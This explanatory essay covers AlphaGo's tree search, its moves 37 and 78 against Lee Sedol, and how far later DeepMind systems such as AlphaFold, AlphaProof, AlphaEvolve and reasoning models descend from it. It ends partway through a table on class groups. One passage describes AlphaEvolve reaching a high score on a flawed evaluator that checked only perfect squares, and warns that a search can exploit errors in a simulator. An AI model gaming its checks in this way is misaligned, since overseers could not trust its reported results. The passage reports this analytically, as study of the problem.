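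For the first 10,000 simulations, the search does not try C. But C's bonus grows with the square root of the total number of simulations, so C eventually overtakes A and B, and the search tries it once. If the value network rates the resulting position at +0.2 and the playout ends in a win, the combined estimate is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.6. This is far above the estimates for A and B, so the search immediately returns to C. Later playouts include both wins and losses, and C's average settles at 0.2, still the best of the three. By 20,000 simulations, C has had more visits than A, so AlphaGo would play it.

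If that first playout had happened to end in a loss, the combined estimate would have been 0.5 × 0.2 − 0.5 × 1 = −0.4. The search would then not have tried C again until the total reached about 2.6 million simulations, even though the value network rated the move favorably. A tiny prior therefore doesn't rule a move out, but it leaves very few simulations in which to find out that the move is good.

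### The version that Lee faced

These training figures describe the AlphaGo of October 2015. It could run on one machine with 48 ordinary processors (CPUs) and 8 GPUs, or across many machines with 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs. The larger set-up won 77 per cent of its games against the smaller one, and beat Fan 5–0. Fan also played five faster, informal games against it that week and won two. The Asia Business Daily's 2024 article *It Felt Like Playing Tennis Against a Wall* calls Lee's win AlphaGo's only defeat, but that is true only of official games.

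DeepMind never described the March 2016 version as fully as the one that beat Fan. It had the same basic design, with larger networks and longer training. Sources differ on its hardware, and the company's own figure is the most trustworthy. Google DeepMind (2017), in a post about a later version, gives 48 of Google's own Tensor Processing Units, which consumed about a quarter as much power as the system that beat Fan. Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol* says AlphaGo used about as much computing power as it had against Fan, but also cites a report in The Economist of 1,920 CPUs and 280 GPUs. That is the largest set-up in the *Nature* paper's test of how AlphaGo's strength grew with hardware, so the magazine may have taken the figure from there.

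According to the British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match*, Hassabis said during the match that AlphaGo could evaluate 10,000 positions per second. It usually took over a minute per move, at least in the first game, which is enough time for roughly 600,000 evaluations. At that rate, AlphaGo could first evaluate a move with a prior of 1 in 10,000 after about a second, if the other moves looked no better than even. If the result was as bad as the one in the example, a minute wouldn't be long enough for AlphaGo to evaluate the move again. IBM's Deep Blue examined thousands of times more positions in its chess match against Kasparov than AlphaGo did against Fan.

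The same version of AlphaGo played all five games against Lee, as posters on a Go forum noted from the live commentary in *Lee Sedol vs. Google DeepMind*. So a change to the program after game three did not cause its loss in game four.

### Move 37

AlphaGo played Black in game two. Lee had a stone on the fourth line from the right-hand edge, and with move 37 AlphaGo placed one diagonally above it, on the fifth line, a move called a shoulder hit. A shoulder hit presses the opponent's stone towards the edge, so the attacker gains influence in the centre while the defender gets territory along the side. This trade is common against a stone on the third line, where the defender gets little territory. Against a stone on the fourth line the defender gets more, and professionals had learned that this was too generous.

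Lee took an unusually long time to answer the move. Michael Redmond, an American 9-dan professional who was commentating in English, told the American Go E-Journal the next day that it had really surprised him. An Younggil, a Korean 8-dan, called it "a rare and intriguing shoulder hit". Fan Hui, quoted on Google Arts & Culture, says that the move "goes against all conventional teaching" and that no experienced human would have played it.

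Google wrote after the match that a human had a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing move 37. That figure is an estimate by AlphaGo's policy network, which had learned mostly from strong amateurs, though people often repeat it as a measurement. It is less remarkable than it sounds, because most legal moves in any Go position are pointless and a good policy network gives them almost no probability. With about 325 empty points on the board, even an equal split would have given each move only about a 1 in 325 chance. Dozens of other moves on that board were probably rated as unlikely as move 37, which stood out from them because it was good.

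Redmond's interview contains the best account of how AlphaGo came to play move 37. A DeepMind programmer had looked through the program's files and told him that the move started with odds of about one in ten thousand, at the edge of the search, and became the first choice after the program analysed the continuations. Redmond said he didn't really understand the mechanics, but they are the same as for move C in the example, where a few good results overcome a tiny prior. DeepMind doesn't seem to have published the move's visit counts and averages, so it is impossible to say how close AlphaGo came to missing it.

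Hassabis wrote in March 2026 that the move proved decisive, because about a hundred moves later the stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo to win. The British Go Association also calls it the apparent turning point. Other experts described the game differently at the time:

- An thought Lee's reply was "exquisite" and that the lead changed hands several times before the endgame. He reserved the word "brilliant" for AlphaGo's moves 151, 157 and 159.
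- Redmond thought Lee had a pretty good chance until the middle game and then played a few slack moves.
- Yoo Changhyuk, a Korean 9-dan whom Hassabis (2016), in *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*, quoted on the day, blamed mistakes that Lee made in overtime.

AlphaGo's own estimates also fit a more gradual win. Hassabis said after the game that the program had become increasingly confident in the second half, well after move 37. Move 37 was probably a strong move that helped AlphaGo win, but its fame has since made it seem as if it decided the game.

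The view that move 37 was a good move has held up better than the view that it decided the game. In *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019), the analysis site AI Sensei analyzed the game with KataGo, a free Go program stronger than any human. It found that KataGo would have exchanged one pair of moves elsewhere first and then played on the same point.

### Move 78

Lee played White again in game four, and the first 11 moves repeated game two. He then took territory along the edges and in the corners, letting AlphaGo build a large area in the centre that he would have to invade later. Japanese players call this strategy amashi. It tends to make the game depend on one big fight, which suited Lee because AlphaGo had been winning by accumulating small advantages. Years later, he said he had felt more at ease once he had lost the match.

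The invasion went badly at first. AlphaGo gave up four stones elsewhere and took the initiative, and by move 76 commentators were starting to think Lee's position was hopeless. With move 78, Lee wedged a stone between AlphaGo's, one diagonal step from the centre of the board. The Chinese professional Gu Li called it a "divine move" and said he had not seen it coming.

AlphaGo's reply was a mistake, as Hassabis tweeted during the game, according to WGBH's *After three losses master Go player scores a win against computer* (2016). In further tweets, reproduced in us-patent.info's *Human outsmarts AI*, he explained that the value network's output was still about 70 per cent at move 79 and "dived" only at move 87. Lee had turned the game around while AlphaGo's estimates still put it comfortably ahead.

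AlphaGo failed in two separate ways at move 78, and the first was that it hadn't prepared for the move. During its own turns, its search also had to predict Lee's replies, using the same formula from his side of the board. Google gives move 78 the same 1 in 10,000 chance as move 37, and Hassabis told BBC radio that the program had rated it vanishingly unlikely. Since Google gives one round number for both moves, the figure is best read as an order of magnitude. The search would have explored the wedge very little before Lee played it.

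But this can't be the whole explanation, because the move's prior no longer mattered once Lee had played it. AlphaGo then had its full thinking time to study the new position, yet it still put its chance of winning at 70 per cent and chose a bad move. So its second failure was misjudging a position it could examine directly.

David Ormerod, who analysed the match for the site Go Game Guru, suspected a known weakness of Monte Carlo tree search. Some positions depend on one precise sequence of moves, and if a single move in the sequence looks unpromising, the search may hardly explore what follows. Wikipedia describes this as pruning. AlphaGo's formula never removes a move for good, but as the unlucky version of move C shows, exploring a move too little can have much the same effect.

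David Silver, the project's lead researcher, pointed to training instead. In a statement that beSUCCESS published, he said that because AlphaGo improved through self-play, it was hard to know where the holes in its knowledge would be, and that Lee had found a sequence in one of them. Self-play could easily leave such holes, because if a program overlooks a certain type of attack, its copies overlook it too and never exploit the weakness. The value network then sees few such positions, and its estimates for them are less reliable. The two explanations fit together, since a wrong value estimate would lead the search away from the right reply. The 70 per cent figure makes Silver's explanation look especially important.

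AlphaGo then made a series of very bad moves, from move 87 to move 101. Lee was ahead by move 92, and An considered move 105 the final losing mistake. The bad moves came from the program's objective, which was to maximise its chance of winning regardless of the margin. When ahead, it would take a 99 per cent chance of winning by a point and a half over an 80 per cent chance of winning by 20 points, which is why some of its moves in game two looked lazy. The same objective is a handicap when the program is behind. Mile Gu, a physicist whom 9to5Google quoted that day, explained that every sensible move then has a low chance of winning, so the program chooses moves that would reverse the game unless the opponent finds one exact answer. Lee found the answers, and AlphaGo lost more points with each failed trick.

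Move 78 probably doesn't work against correct defence. Redmond called it "really brilliant" on the day, but Garlock (2016), in *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa*, reports that a careful review had convinced him by the next morning that it failed. DeepMind's team was still trying to understand AlphaGo's reply. A forum thread, *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo*, mentions early reports that Gu and Ke Jie had found continuations that favoured Lee. Analysis with stronger programs later supported Redmond's conclusion. According to AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020), KataGo would have played a calm reply and kept a comfortable lead.

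Move 78 was still a reasonable choice, because Lee was losing, had no good alternatives, and needed a complicated position in which his opponent might go wrong. A poster in *Revisiting Lee Sedol's match 4 "God move"*, a 2018 forum thread, suggested that Lee had sensed how AlphaGo played and expected a bad response. Lee's own comments partly support this. According to DW's *Lee scores first victory against AlphaGo*, he said after the game that the program handled unexpected moves badly and had more difficulty playing black.

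AlphaGo's estimates supported his view about the colour. The detailed match commentaries that DeepMind published that September state that the program's data clearly showed a preference for white (quoted in Garlock, 2016, *DeepMind Publishes AlphaGo-Lee Sedol Commentaries After "Exhaustive Analysis"*). Lee had therefore given AlphaGo its preferred colour when he asked to play black in game five.

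### Was move 37 creative?

People commonly call an idea creative if it is new, surprising and valuable. Move 37 surprised professionals, and KataGo's analysis is good evidence that it was valuable. It is harder to establish that the move was new, because An called this type of shoulder hit rare, which implies that people had played it before, though presumably not in that position.

The way AlphaGo chose the move supports Hassabis's claim. Its knowledge of human play counted heavily against the move. Support for the move came entirely from the search and from a value network that had learned from self-play. So AlphaGo reached a judgement that its human examples would not have led it to. Lee was persuaded, and Google DeepMind quotes him as saying, "Surely, AlphaGo is creative."

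Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Player* argued that AlphaGo's algorithms contained no novel insights, only old-fashioned neural networks and machine learning with superb engineering. This criticism concerns DeepMind's originality and doesn't settle whether the move was creative, since a program built from familiar techniques can still play an unfamiliar move. It also seems too harsh, because nobody had previously built a value network that worked well for Go.

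A better sceptical argument starts from the fact that the rules gave AlphaGo a complete list of legal moves and an unmistakable result at the end of every game. It only had to test moves on that list, very quickly, against a good estimate of the result. AlphaGo played the unconventional move 37 because that move's visit count overtook the others, and nothing in the program corresponds to the "moment of inspiration" Fan described. AlphaGo wasn't searching for originality either, since its formula favours conventional moves.

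This argument would apply equally to Lee, who chose from the same list of legal moves, yet nobody concludes that he wasn't creative. By Google's estimate, his move 78 was just as improbable as move 37, and AlphaGo's move was, if anything, sounder. A sceptic could reply that Lee may have chosen his move for a particular opponent whose habits he had been studying for four games, while AlphaGo played the same way against everyone. That difference is real, but it concerns understanding an opponent, and plenty of creative work doesn't involve one. It seems fair to call move 37 creative in the limited sense of finding something good that experts had dismissed.

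Hassabis had been more cautious seven weeks before the reunion, when he called the move only a "glimpse" of AI's potential in his March 2026 essay. He also set a harder test there, which was to invent a game as deep, elegant and worthy of study as Go. AlphaGo's method can't pass that test as it stands, because it needs a score. Every game of Go ends in +1 or −1, and all of AlphaGo's learning traces back to those numbers. Nobody has a similar score for how good a new game is. A program could perhaps measure depth by having copies of itself play the game and checking how much they improve with practice. Elegance is much harder to measure, and it took people many centuries to find out how much study Go was worth.

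### AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

The version of AlphaGo that beat Lee began its search with the moves KGS players tended to make. Fan called AlphaGo "unconstrained by human biases" in DeepMind's September 2016 commentaries, and a DeepMind post in April 2017 credited it with "a lack of preconceptions", but neither description was literally true of that version. Both were much closer to the truth for AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in October 2017.

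AlphaGo Zero started with random moves and learned only from games against itself. According to The Morning Paper's summary, *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017), DeepMind gave it the rules of Go but no human games or advice on strategy. It replaced AlphaGo's separate policy and value networks with one network that had two outputs, and it dropped the fast playouts.

Its training was also simpler. AlphaGo had used search mainly to play well, but AlphaGo Zero also used it to train its network. For each move in a self-play game, the program ran 1,600 simulations in about 0.4 seconds. This search usually found better moves than the network did alone, so DeepMind trained the network to predict the moves the search had favored, as well as the game's winner. A better network improved the next round of searches, which gave the network better moves to learn from.

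After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee. After three days and 4.9 million games, it beat that version by 100 games to 0, using 4 Tensor Processing Units while the older version used 48. After 40 days, it was also stronger than the version that beat Ke Jie in 2017.

DeepMind also trained a network on human games for comparison. It played better than AlphaGo Zero for about the first day of training. AlphaGo Zero then overtook it, even though the network trained on human games was better at predicting professionals' moves. AlphaGo Zero couldn't have produced a figure like 1 in 10,000 for move 37, because no part of it estimated how likely a person was to play a move.

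AlphaZero, which DeepMind first described in December 2017, applied the same method to Go, chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. After a few hours of training, it played better than Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs at the time. In a match of 1,000 games, it won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. It examined about 60,000 positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million. Although chess players had been analysing their game with computers for decades, AlphaZero still found strategies that interested them.

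In chess, shogi and Go, both players can see the whole board, and the rules determine exactly what each move does and who has won. AlphaZero relied on these properties because it learned from the results of millions of simulated games.

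## Which later scientific results came from AlphaGo's methods?

In his March 2026 essay, Hassabis traces many of Google DeepMind's systems back to AlphaGo, including AlphaFold, the theorem prover AlphaProof, the coding agent AlphaEvolve and the AI co-scientist, as well as Gemini's reasoning abilities. He writes that he knew "the moment we won the match in Seoul" that the technology was ready for science.

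AlphaProof uses AlphaGo's technique, a tree search guided by neural networks that improve through self-play, but AlphaFold, which won Hassabis his Nobel Prize, uses almost none of it. AlphaGo could also have helped later systems by providing some of their people, or through the money and confidence that follow a famous success. The essay doesn't distinguish between these kinds of influence.

### AlphaFold

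A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids, called the sequence, fairly easily, but finding the shape by experiment takes months or years per protein. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes the second version of AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shape from the sequence. Such prediction had been an open problem for more than 50 years. When the paper was published, biologists had worked out the structures of around 100,000 different proteins but knew the sequences of billions.

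An average protein could in principle take about 10^300 shapes. In Hassabis and Manyika (2026), *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science*, a published conversation between two Google executives, Hassabis compares this number with the 10^170 positions in Go. He says AlphaGo and AlphaFold both handled this difficulty by learning what was plausible and then searching only a tiny part of the possibilities. This describes AlphaGo well, but AlphaFold 2 predicts where the atoms go directly and then refines that one prediction, rather than searching through candidate shapes in this way.

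Its most useful clues come from evolution. The same protein occurs with small differences in many species. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often goes with a matching mutation in the other, because otherwise they would no longer fit together. So positions that are far apart on the chain but vary together are probably neighbours in the folded shape. According to *Starting at Go*, researchers had begun using such statistical methods by around 2010, well before AlphaGo.

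The first AlphaFold, in 2018, used a neural network to predict the distances between amino acids, and then adjusted a structure step by step until it fitted them. AlphaFold 2 was a completely new design. It works roughly like this:

1. It looks up related sequences in databases and lines them up in a table, with one row per sequence and one column per position on the chain.
2. It sets up a second table with an entry for every pair of amino acids, which holds information about how the two sit relative to each other.
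3. It passes both tables through 48 network blocks that keep updating each table from the other. The blocks use attention, a technique in which the network learns which other entries matter for the one it is updating.
4. It treats each amino acid as a separate rigid piece, starts all the pieces at the same point, and moves and turns them into place.
5. It feeds the result back in and repeats the process, normally three times.

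The pair table has to describe a structure that could physically exist. If amino acid A is close to B, and B is close to C, then A can't be far from C. The network therefore treats sets of three amino acids as triangles and uses information about two sides to correct the third.

DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 mainly by supervised learning, which means showing a network the correct answers, in this case structures that biologists had found by experiment. Training reduced the distance between the predicted and true positions of the atoms. DeepMind then ran a trained network on about 350,000 other sequences, kept its most confident predictions, and trained a new network on a mixture of these and the experimental structures. This is the closest AlphaFold comes to self-play, because one network learned from another's output. But there was no game and no reward for winning, and Jumper and colleagues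 report that the design reaches high accuracy with the experimental structures alone.

AlphaFold's link with AlphaGo is therefore mostly through shared people and the confidence that came from AlphaGo's success. Silver, Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu co-wrote both *Nature* papers, but the AlphaFold paper's other 31 authors did not work on the AlphaGo one. AlphaGo's success probably made it easier to justify years of expensive work on proteins, though no one can know what Google would have funded without it.

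### How accurate is AlphaFold?

The best evidence comes from CASP, a blind test that the field holds every two years. *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* explains that the organisers give research groups the sequences of proteins whose structures are newly solved or nearly solved, but not yet public. The organisers choose proteins that are harder than average, and the groups typically have three weeks to send in predictions.

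In the 2020 round, CASP14, AlphaFold 2 had a median error of 0.96 ångströms for the protein's backbone, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. These figures leave out the worst-fitting 5 per cent of each structure. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide. *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates* gives the summed scores CASP uses to rank the groups as 244.0 for AlphaFold 2 and 92.1 for the runner-up. AlphaFold 2 also did well outside the contest, with a median error of 1.46 ångströms on about 3,000 complete protein chains whose structures biologists had published after the training data ended.

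DeepMind later predicted structures for about 200 million proteins and put them in a free database, which Hassabis says over 3 million researchers use. Experiments have checked only a small fraction of these predictions, so it is wrong to say, as people sometimes do, that AlphaFold solved 200 million protein-folding problems. AlphaFold gives a confidence score for each amino acid, which is a good but imperfect guide to accuracy (the correlation for whole chains was 0.76). A researcher who needs the exact position of a few atoms may still have to determine the structure in the laboratory.

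AlphaFold also predicts only a protein's finished shape, not how the chain folds into it, which is another part of the folding problem. Hassabis calls AlphaFold 2's output a "static snapshot", whereas real proteins move and change shape when they interact with other molecules. AlphaFold 3 predicts how proteins fit together with each other and with molecules such as DNA, but only in pairs. Hassabis's essay refers to "all 200 million proteins known to science", but Jumper and colleagues counted known sequences in the billions, so he presumably means the proteins in a standard catalogue.

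AlphaFold is still a significant achievement, because for many purposes a good prediction in minutes is more useful than an exact answer in a year. But its success is stronger evidence for the value of neural networks in general, and of a large public archive of experimental results, than for the value of AlphaGo's methods.

### AlphaProof

Hassabis calls AlphaProof the "most direct descendant of AlphaGo's architecture", a description that fits its technique. AlphaProof proves theorems in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Proofs in Lean are code, and as Asterisk's *automating math* explains, the software can verify that a proof's conclusions follow from its assumptions, so it rejects false steps even when they look convincing.

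AlphaProof treats proving a theorem as a one-player game. The position is the list of statements that still need a proof. A move is a tactic, such as "use induction", which replaces a statement with simpler ones. The player wins when nothing is left to prove. AlphaProof uses a language model to suggest promising tactics, much as AlphaGo's policy network suggested moves, and explores their results with a tree search like AlphaZero's.

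The game differs from Go in two important ways. Go has a complete list of legal moves, but a tactic can contain almost any mathematical expression, so AlphaProof's model has to compose its moves. Some tactics also leave several statements that must all be proved. *AlphaProof Paper*, notes on an account by the co-author Julian Schrittwieser, describes how the search passes back the value of the hardest one.

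Suppose AlphaProof is trying to prove that 1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2 for every whole number n. To use induction, it must prove that the formula holds for n = 1, and that if the formula holds for some n, it also holds for n + 1. If the network rates its chances of proving these at 0.95 and 0.30 (both numbers are invented), induction gets the lower value, 0.30. An average of 0.625 would be misleading because the proof needs both statements. Similarly, a move in Go is only as good as its result against the opponent's best reply.

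AlphaProof needed far more practice problems than people had written in Lean. DeepMind therefore trained a version of Gemini to translate about a million problems in ordinary language into Lean, often in many different ways, which produced about 80 million formal statements. Some translations were wrong, but the lead author, Thomas Hubert, says in *DeepMind's latest* that "there are many ways you can capitalize on approximate translations". A mistranslated problem is still a definite statement that AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove. DeepMind used each proof that Lean accepted to reinforce the model, which improved its chances on harder problems.

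*Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), the AlphaProof paper, also lists AlphaGo team members Hassabis, Silver, Schrittwieser and Aja Huang as authors. Huang had placed AlphaGo's stones on the board opposite Lee.

In July 2024 DeepMind tested AlphaProof and a separate geometry program, AlphaGeometry 2, on the six problems of that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that the two programs solved four problems and scored 28 points out of 42, one point below a gold medal. AlphaProof solved three of the four, including the hardest problem of the contest, which only five of the 609 human contestants solved. It did not solve either of the two combinatorics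 problems.

The score met the "silver-medal standard", but the conditions differed from those the students faced. People translated the problems into Lean by hand, and AlphaProof took up to three days on some of them, while the students had two sessions of four and a half hours. AlphaProof also kept training during the contest on self-generated variations of the problems. The result was still a milestone in 2024, although AI systems have since gone far beyond olympiad problems.

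### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve looks for better computer programs. A user supplies a starting program and an evaluator, a second program that runs each candidate and scores it. Gemini models propose changes to the code, and the evaluator scores the new versions. AlphaEvolve stores the best versions in a database and includes some of them in its next requests to Gemini. The loop repeats until someone stops it or the scores stop improving.

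Hassabis compares this with AlphaGo's search for the best move. Both systems use a neural network to suggest likely candidates and then spend more effort on those that score well. But AlphaEvolve has no self-play, value network or Monte Carlo tree search. It also doesn't learn in the way AlphaGo did. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) points out that the language models are not trained on the problem they are working on. Programmers had been evolving code by mutation and selection for decades before AlphaGo, and the main addition was a language model that could suggest sensible mutations.

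Its best-known result concerns matrix multiplication, an operation on grids of numbers that takes up most of the computing time in modern AI. The usual way to multiply two 2×2 matrices needs eight multiplications of individual numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven, but it requires more additions. A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 grid of 2×2 blocks, so using Strassen's method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64.

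In May 2025, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* announced a method for multiplying 4×4 matrices that needs 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's. The AlphaEvolve system redesigned an optimisation program, which then found the method. The saving compounds when the method is used on blocks within blocks. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns there are six levels, and (48/49)^6 is about 0.88, so the new method needs roughly 12 per cent fewer multiplications than Strassen's. In practice, the extra additions could easily cancel out that saving.

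Hassabis calls this AlphaEvolve's "own Move 37 moment". The comparison is reasonable, but the result has a more complicated history than the announcement suggested:

- Igor Kaporin had published a similar result in November 2024, six months earlier, as Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, point out.
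- AlphaEvolve's method used complex numbers, which involve the square root of −1. The computer scientist Davis (2025), in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, objected that multiplying two complex numbers takes three ordinary multiplications, so for ordinary matrices the true count was somewhere between 50 and 144.
- Dumas and colleagues answered that objection the same month by converting the method to fractions, with the count still at 48. Kaporin's method apparently can't be converted in this way, so AlphaEvolve's was the more useful discovery.

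According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), AlphaEvolve matched the best known method for 38 of the 54 matrix sizes it tried and improved on it for 14. It did worse on the other two.

DeepMind had already worked on the same problem in 2022 with AlphaTensor, which Hassabis leaves out of his essay even though it was much closer to AlphaGo. AlphaTensor was built on AlphaZero and treated the search for a method as a one-player game. It reduced 4×4 matrix multiplication to 47 multiplications, but only in binary arithmetic, where 1 + 1 = 0. Davis writes that DeepMind has conceded that AlphaTensor was a dead end because it could not extend the system to other problems.

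Some of the best results since then have come from programs that use no neural network. A flip-graph search starts with any correct method and repeatedly swaps terms between its multiplications without changing the answer, until occasionally a multiplication cancels out. A fast random walk like this can beat a trained network when every step is guaranteed to be correct and takes very little computation. Perminov (2026), in *Fast Matrix Multiplication in Small Formats*, used this approach to improve the records for 79 matrix sizes, with software that can run on a laptop. Medley, Gokul and colleagues (2026), in *GPU-Accelerated Search for Fast Matrix Multiplication over $\mathbb{F}_2$*, ran more than a billion steps per second and reduced 7×7 multiplication in binary arithmetic to 245 multiplications, three fewer than before. Flip-graph searches had already beaten AlphaTensor's 5×5 record before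 these two papers.

AlphaEvolve has also helped with the more theoretical question of how fast the work of multiplying matrices must grow as they become enormous. For n×n matrices the number of operations grows roughly as n^ω, and nobody knows the smallest possible ω. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues, August 2026) lowered the best upper limit on ω from 2.371339 to 2.371177. About 60 per cent of that gain came from the researchers' own improvements to the optimisation, and the rest came from AlphaEvolve's subsequent work. Methods with such low exponents are useless for matrices of any practical size.

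A year after launching AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind reported in *AlphaEvolve* (2026) that the system had improved a program that corrects DNA sequencing errors, cutting mistakes in the detection of genetic variants by 30 per cent. It had also suggested circuits for a quantum computer with a tenth of the previous error. These are the company's own figures, and in both cases AlphaEvolve improved a scientist's tool rather than making the discovery itself. Better tools are still a real contribution to science, so Davis's view in June 2025 that there was "zero evidence" AlphaEvolve would be useful for science outside mathematics now looks too pessimistic.

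### Reasoning models

Hassabis writes that the latest Gemini models reason with "some of the techniques" that DeepMind pioneered with AlphaGo and AlphaZero. He doesn't name the techniques, so the claim is easiest to judge by comparing it with methods that other companies have published.

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a large collection of text. Developers later added reinforcement learning, at first with rewards based on people's ratings of the answers. Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer, came largely from adding a reward for answers that a program can check. OpenAI released the first well-known one, o1, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek published a detailed method for training one in January 2025.

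In DeepSeek's recipe, the model attempts the same mathematics or programming problem many times, and a simple program checks only the final answers, not the individual steps. Suppose a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. If two attempts out of eight are right, the average is 0.25, so the right attempts are 0.75 above average and the wrong ones 0.25 below. Training makes the word choices in the right attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely. Over many problems, the model picks up habits that tend to lead to right answers, such as checking its working.

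This closely resembles AlphaGo's self-play training, which also rewarded whole games rather than single moves. But the basic ideas are older than AlphaGo. The computer scientist Ronald Williams published a training rule of this type in 1992, when the backgammon program TD-Gammon was already learning from self-play.

DeepSeek's training method lacks most of what made AlphaGo distinctive. It has no value network, and DeepSeek tried Monte Carlo tree search but gave it up, partly because a text has vastly more possible continuations than a board game. Instead, its model explores within a single output, starting on one approach and switching to another if the first fails.

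Reasoning models are therefore better described as similar to AlphaGo than as derived from it. Gemini may be more closely related to AlphaGo than DeepSeek's model is, because Google also built AlphaProof, but Google hasn't published enough to show it. AlphaGo probably mattered most for showing the field that a network could start by copying people and then surpass them through reinforcement learning.

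### Why automatic checking matters

Hassabis told Manyika that he looks for three things in a scientific problem: a huge space of possible answers, enough data or a simulator to learn from, and a clear objective to maximise or minimise. Many problems meet the first condition, but the other two are much harder to meet, and both depend on a way to tell a good answer from a bad one.

| System | AlphaGo-style tree search | Reinforcement learning | What separates good answers from bad |
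|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | Yes | Yes | The result of the game |
| AlphaFold 2 | No | No | Structures found by experiment |
| AlphaTensor | Yes | Yes | Exact algebra |
| AlphaProof | Yes | Yes | Lean |
| AlphaEvolve | No | No | The user's evaluator |
| Reasoning models | Usually not | Yes | Known answers, software tests, human ratings |

The systems in the table share few techniques, but each had a quick way to check its answers. Speed matters because training can take so many attempts. AlphaProof trained on millions of problems, and a laboratory that ran one experiment a day would need about 2,700 years to run a million. AlphaFold avoided this delay only because biologists had already done the experiments. Hassabis says that they had collected about 150,000 structures over 30 to 40 years, and that this was "just about enough" data. Few other sciences have an archive as large, accurate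 and freely available.

The check also has to measure the right thing. In one experiment from *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), the researchers told AlphaEvolve to find a construction that worked for every whole number, but scored it only on perfect squares such as 4, 9 and 16. It found the best possible answer for all the perfect squares, but the program the researchers examined was only sometimes optimal for other numbers.

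Much of science has no easy, reliable way to check whether an idea is right. In medicine, it takes years of trials to find out whether a treatment helps patients without harming them. Weather forecasters can check their predictions every day, but a climate scientist who predicts the effect of a policy over 50 years has to wait decades for the result and can't repeat the experiment. Economists can rarely test how a recession would have gone with a different interest rate. In these fields AI can still read the literature, analyse data and propose ideas, but it can't improve through millions of tested attempts as AlphaGo did.

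The AI co-scientist shows how much work it can take to check an idea. Hassabis writes that its agents "debate" hypotheses, and that the system independently reached the same idea about antimicrobial resistance as researchers at Imperial College London. This result is impressive, but people could tell the idea was right only because the Imperial team had spent years developing it and testing it in experiments. Exchanges between language models can filter out weak ideas, but they can't replace those experiments.

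Simulators might fill part of the gap. Hassabis hopes to build a virtual cell in which researchers could explore ideas orders of magnitude faster than in a laboratory, then use the laboratory mainly to confirm the results. But a search is good at finding answers that score well, including those that score well only because the simulator is wrong. AlphaGo similarly overestimated its chances of winning after move 78. That mistake soon became clear during the game, but an error in a simulated cell could go unnoticed until someone ran the real experiment.

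## Is a golden age of science under way, as Hassabis predicted?

Hassabis's prediction combines several claims, some of which could prove true while others prove false. For example, AI could transform mathematics without leading to any cures, or design excellent drugs without coming close to solving all diseases in 10 to 20 years. He also expects new energy sources and materials. He expects AGI within a few years, which would make the other claims more plausible.

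Hassabis has been vague about when the golden age starts. In April he told President Lee that humanity was entering it. In his conversation with Manyika, he expected AI tools to "usher in a new golden era of discovery" over the next decade or so, with human experts still supplying the hypotheses. Later in that conversation, he hoped that people would be living in a new golden era by 2050. Such flexible dates make the prediction as a whole almost impossible to refute, but its parts are easier to test.

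### Mathematics

The strongest evidence for Hassabis's prediction comes from mathematics. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven Millennium Prize problems worth $1 million each. The equations describe how fluids move, and nobody knew whether a smooth flow could "blow up", meaning its speed becomes infinite after a finite time. OpenAI proved that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, and a computer checked the proof.

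OpenAI's AI agents found the solution in 88 hours. In *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics' Biggest Problems?*, Awan (2026) stresses how much human research came before the solution. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen that work. Their dispute over credit doesn't affect whether the proof is right.

Experts had not expected this so soon. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. It happened ten months after the forecast came out.

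Google DeepMind's biggest result of the autumn, in December, concerns how numbers break into factors. An ordinary whole number is a product of primes in only one way, but in some larger number systems this fails. If you add the square root of −5 to the whole numbers, 6 equals both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5) × (1 − √−5), and none of those four factors breaks down further. Mathematicians measure how badly unique factorisation fails with a finite object called the class group, which has a single element exactly when factorisation is unique.

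In 1984 Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted how often each possible class group should turn up among imaginary quadratic fields, the systems built from the square root of a negative number. Part of each class group is its 5-torsion, which consists of the elements that give 1 when five copies of them are multiplied together. The number of such elements is always a power of 5. *Cohen-Lenstra heuristics and vanishing of zeta functions for superelliptic curves* (2026) gives the general formula, and for the prime 5 it works out like this:

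| Elements in the 5-torsion | Predicted share of fields | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.03% | 0.760 |
| 5 | 23.76% | 1.188 |
| 25 | 0.21% | 0.052 |
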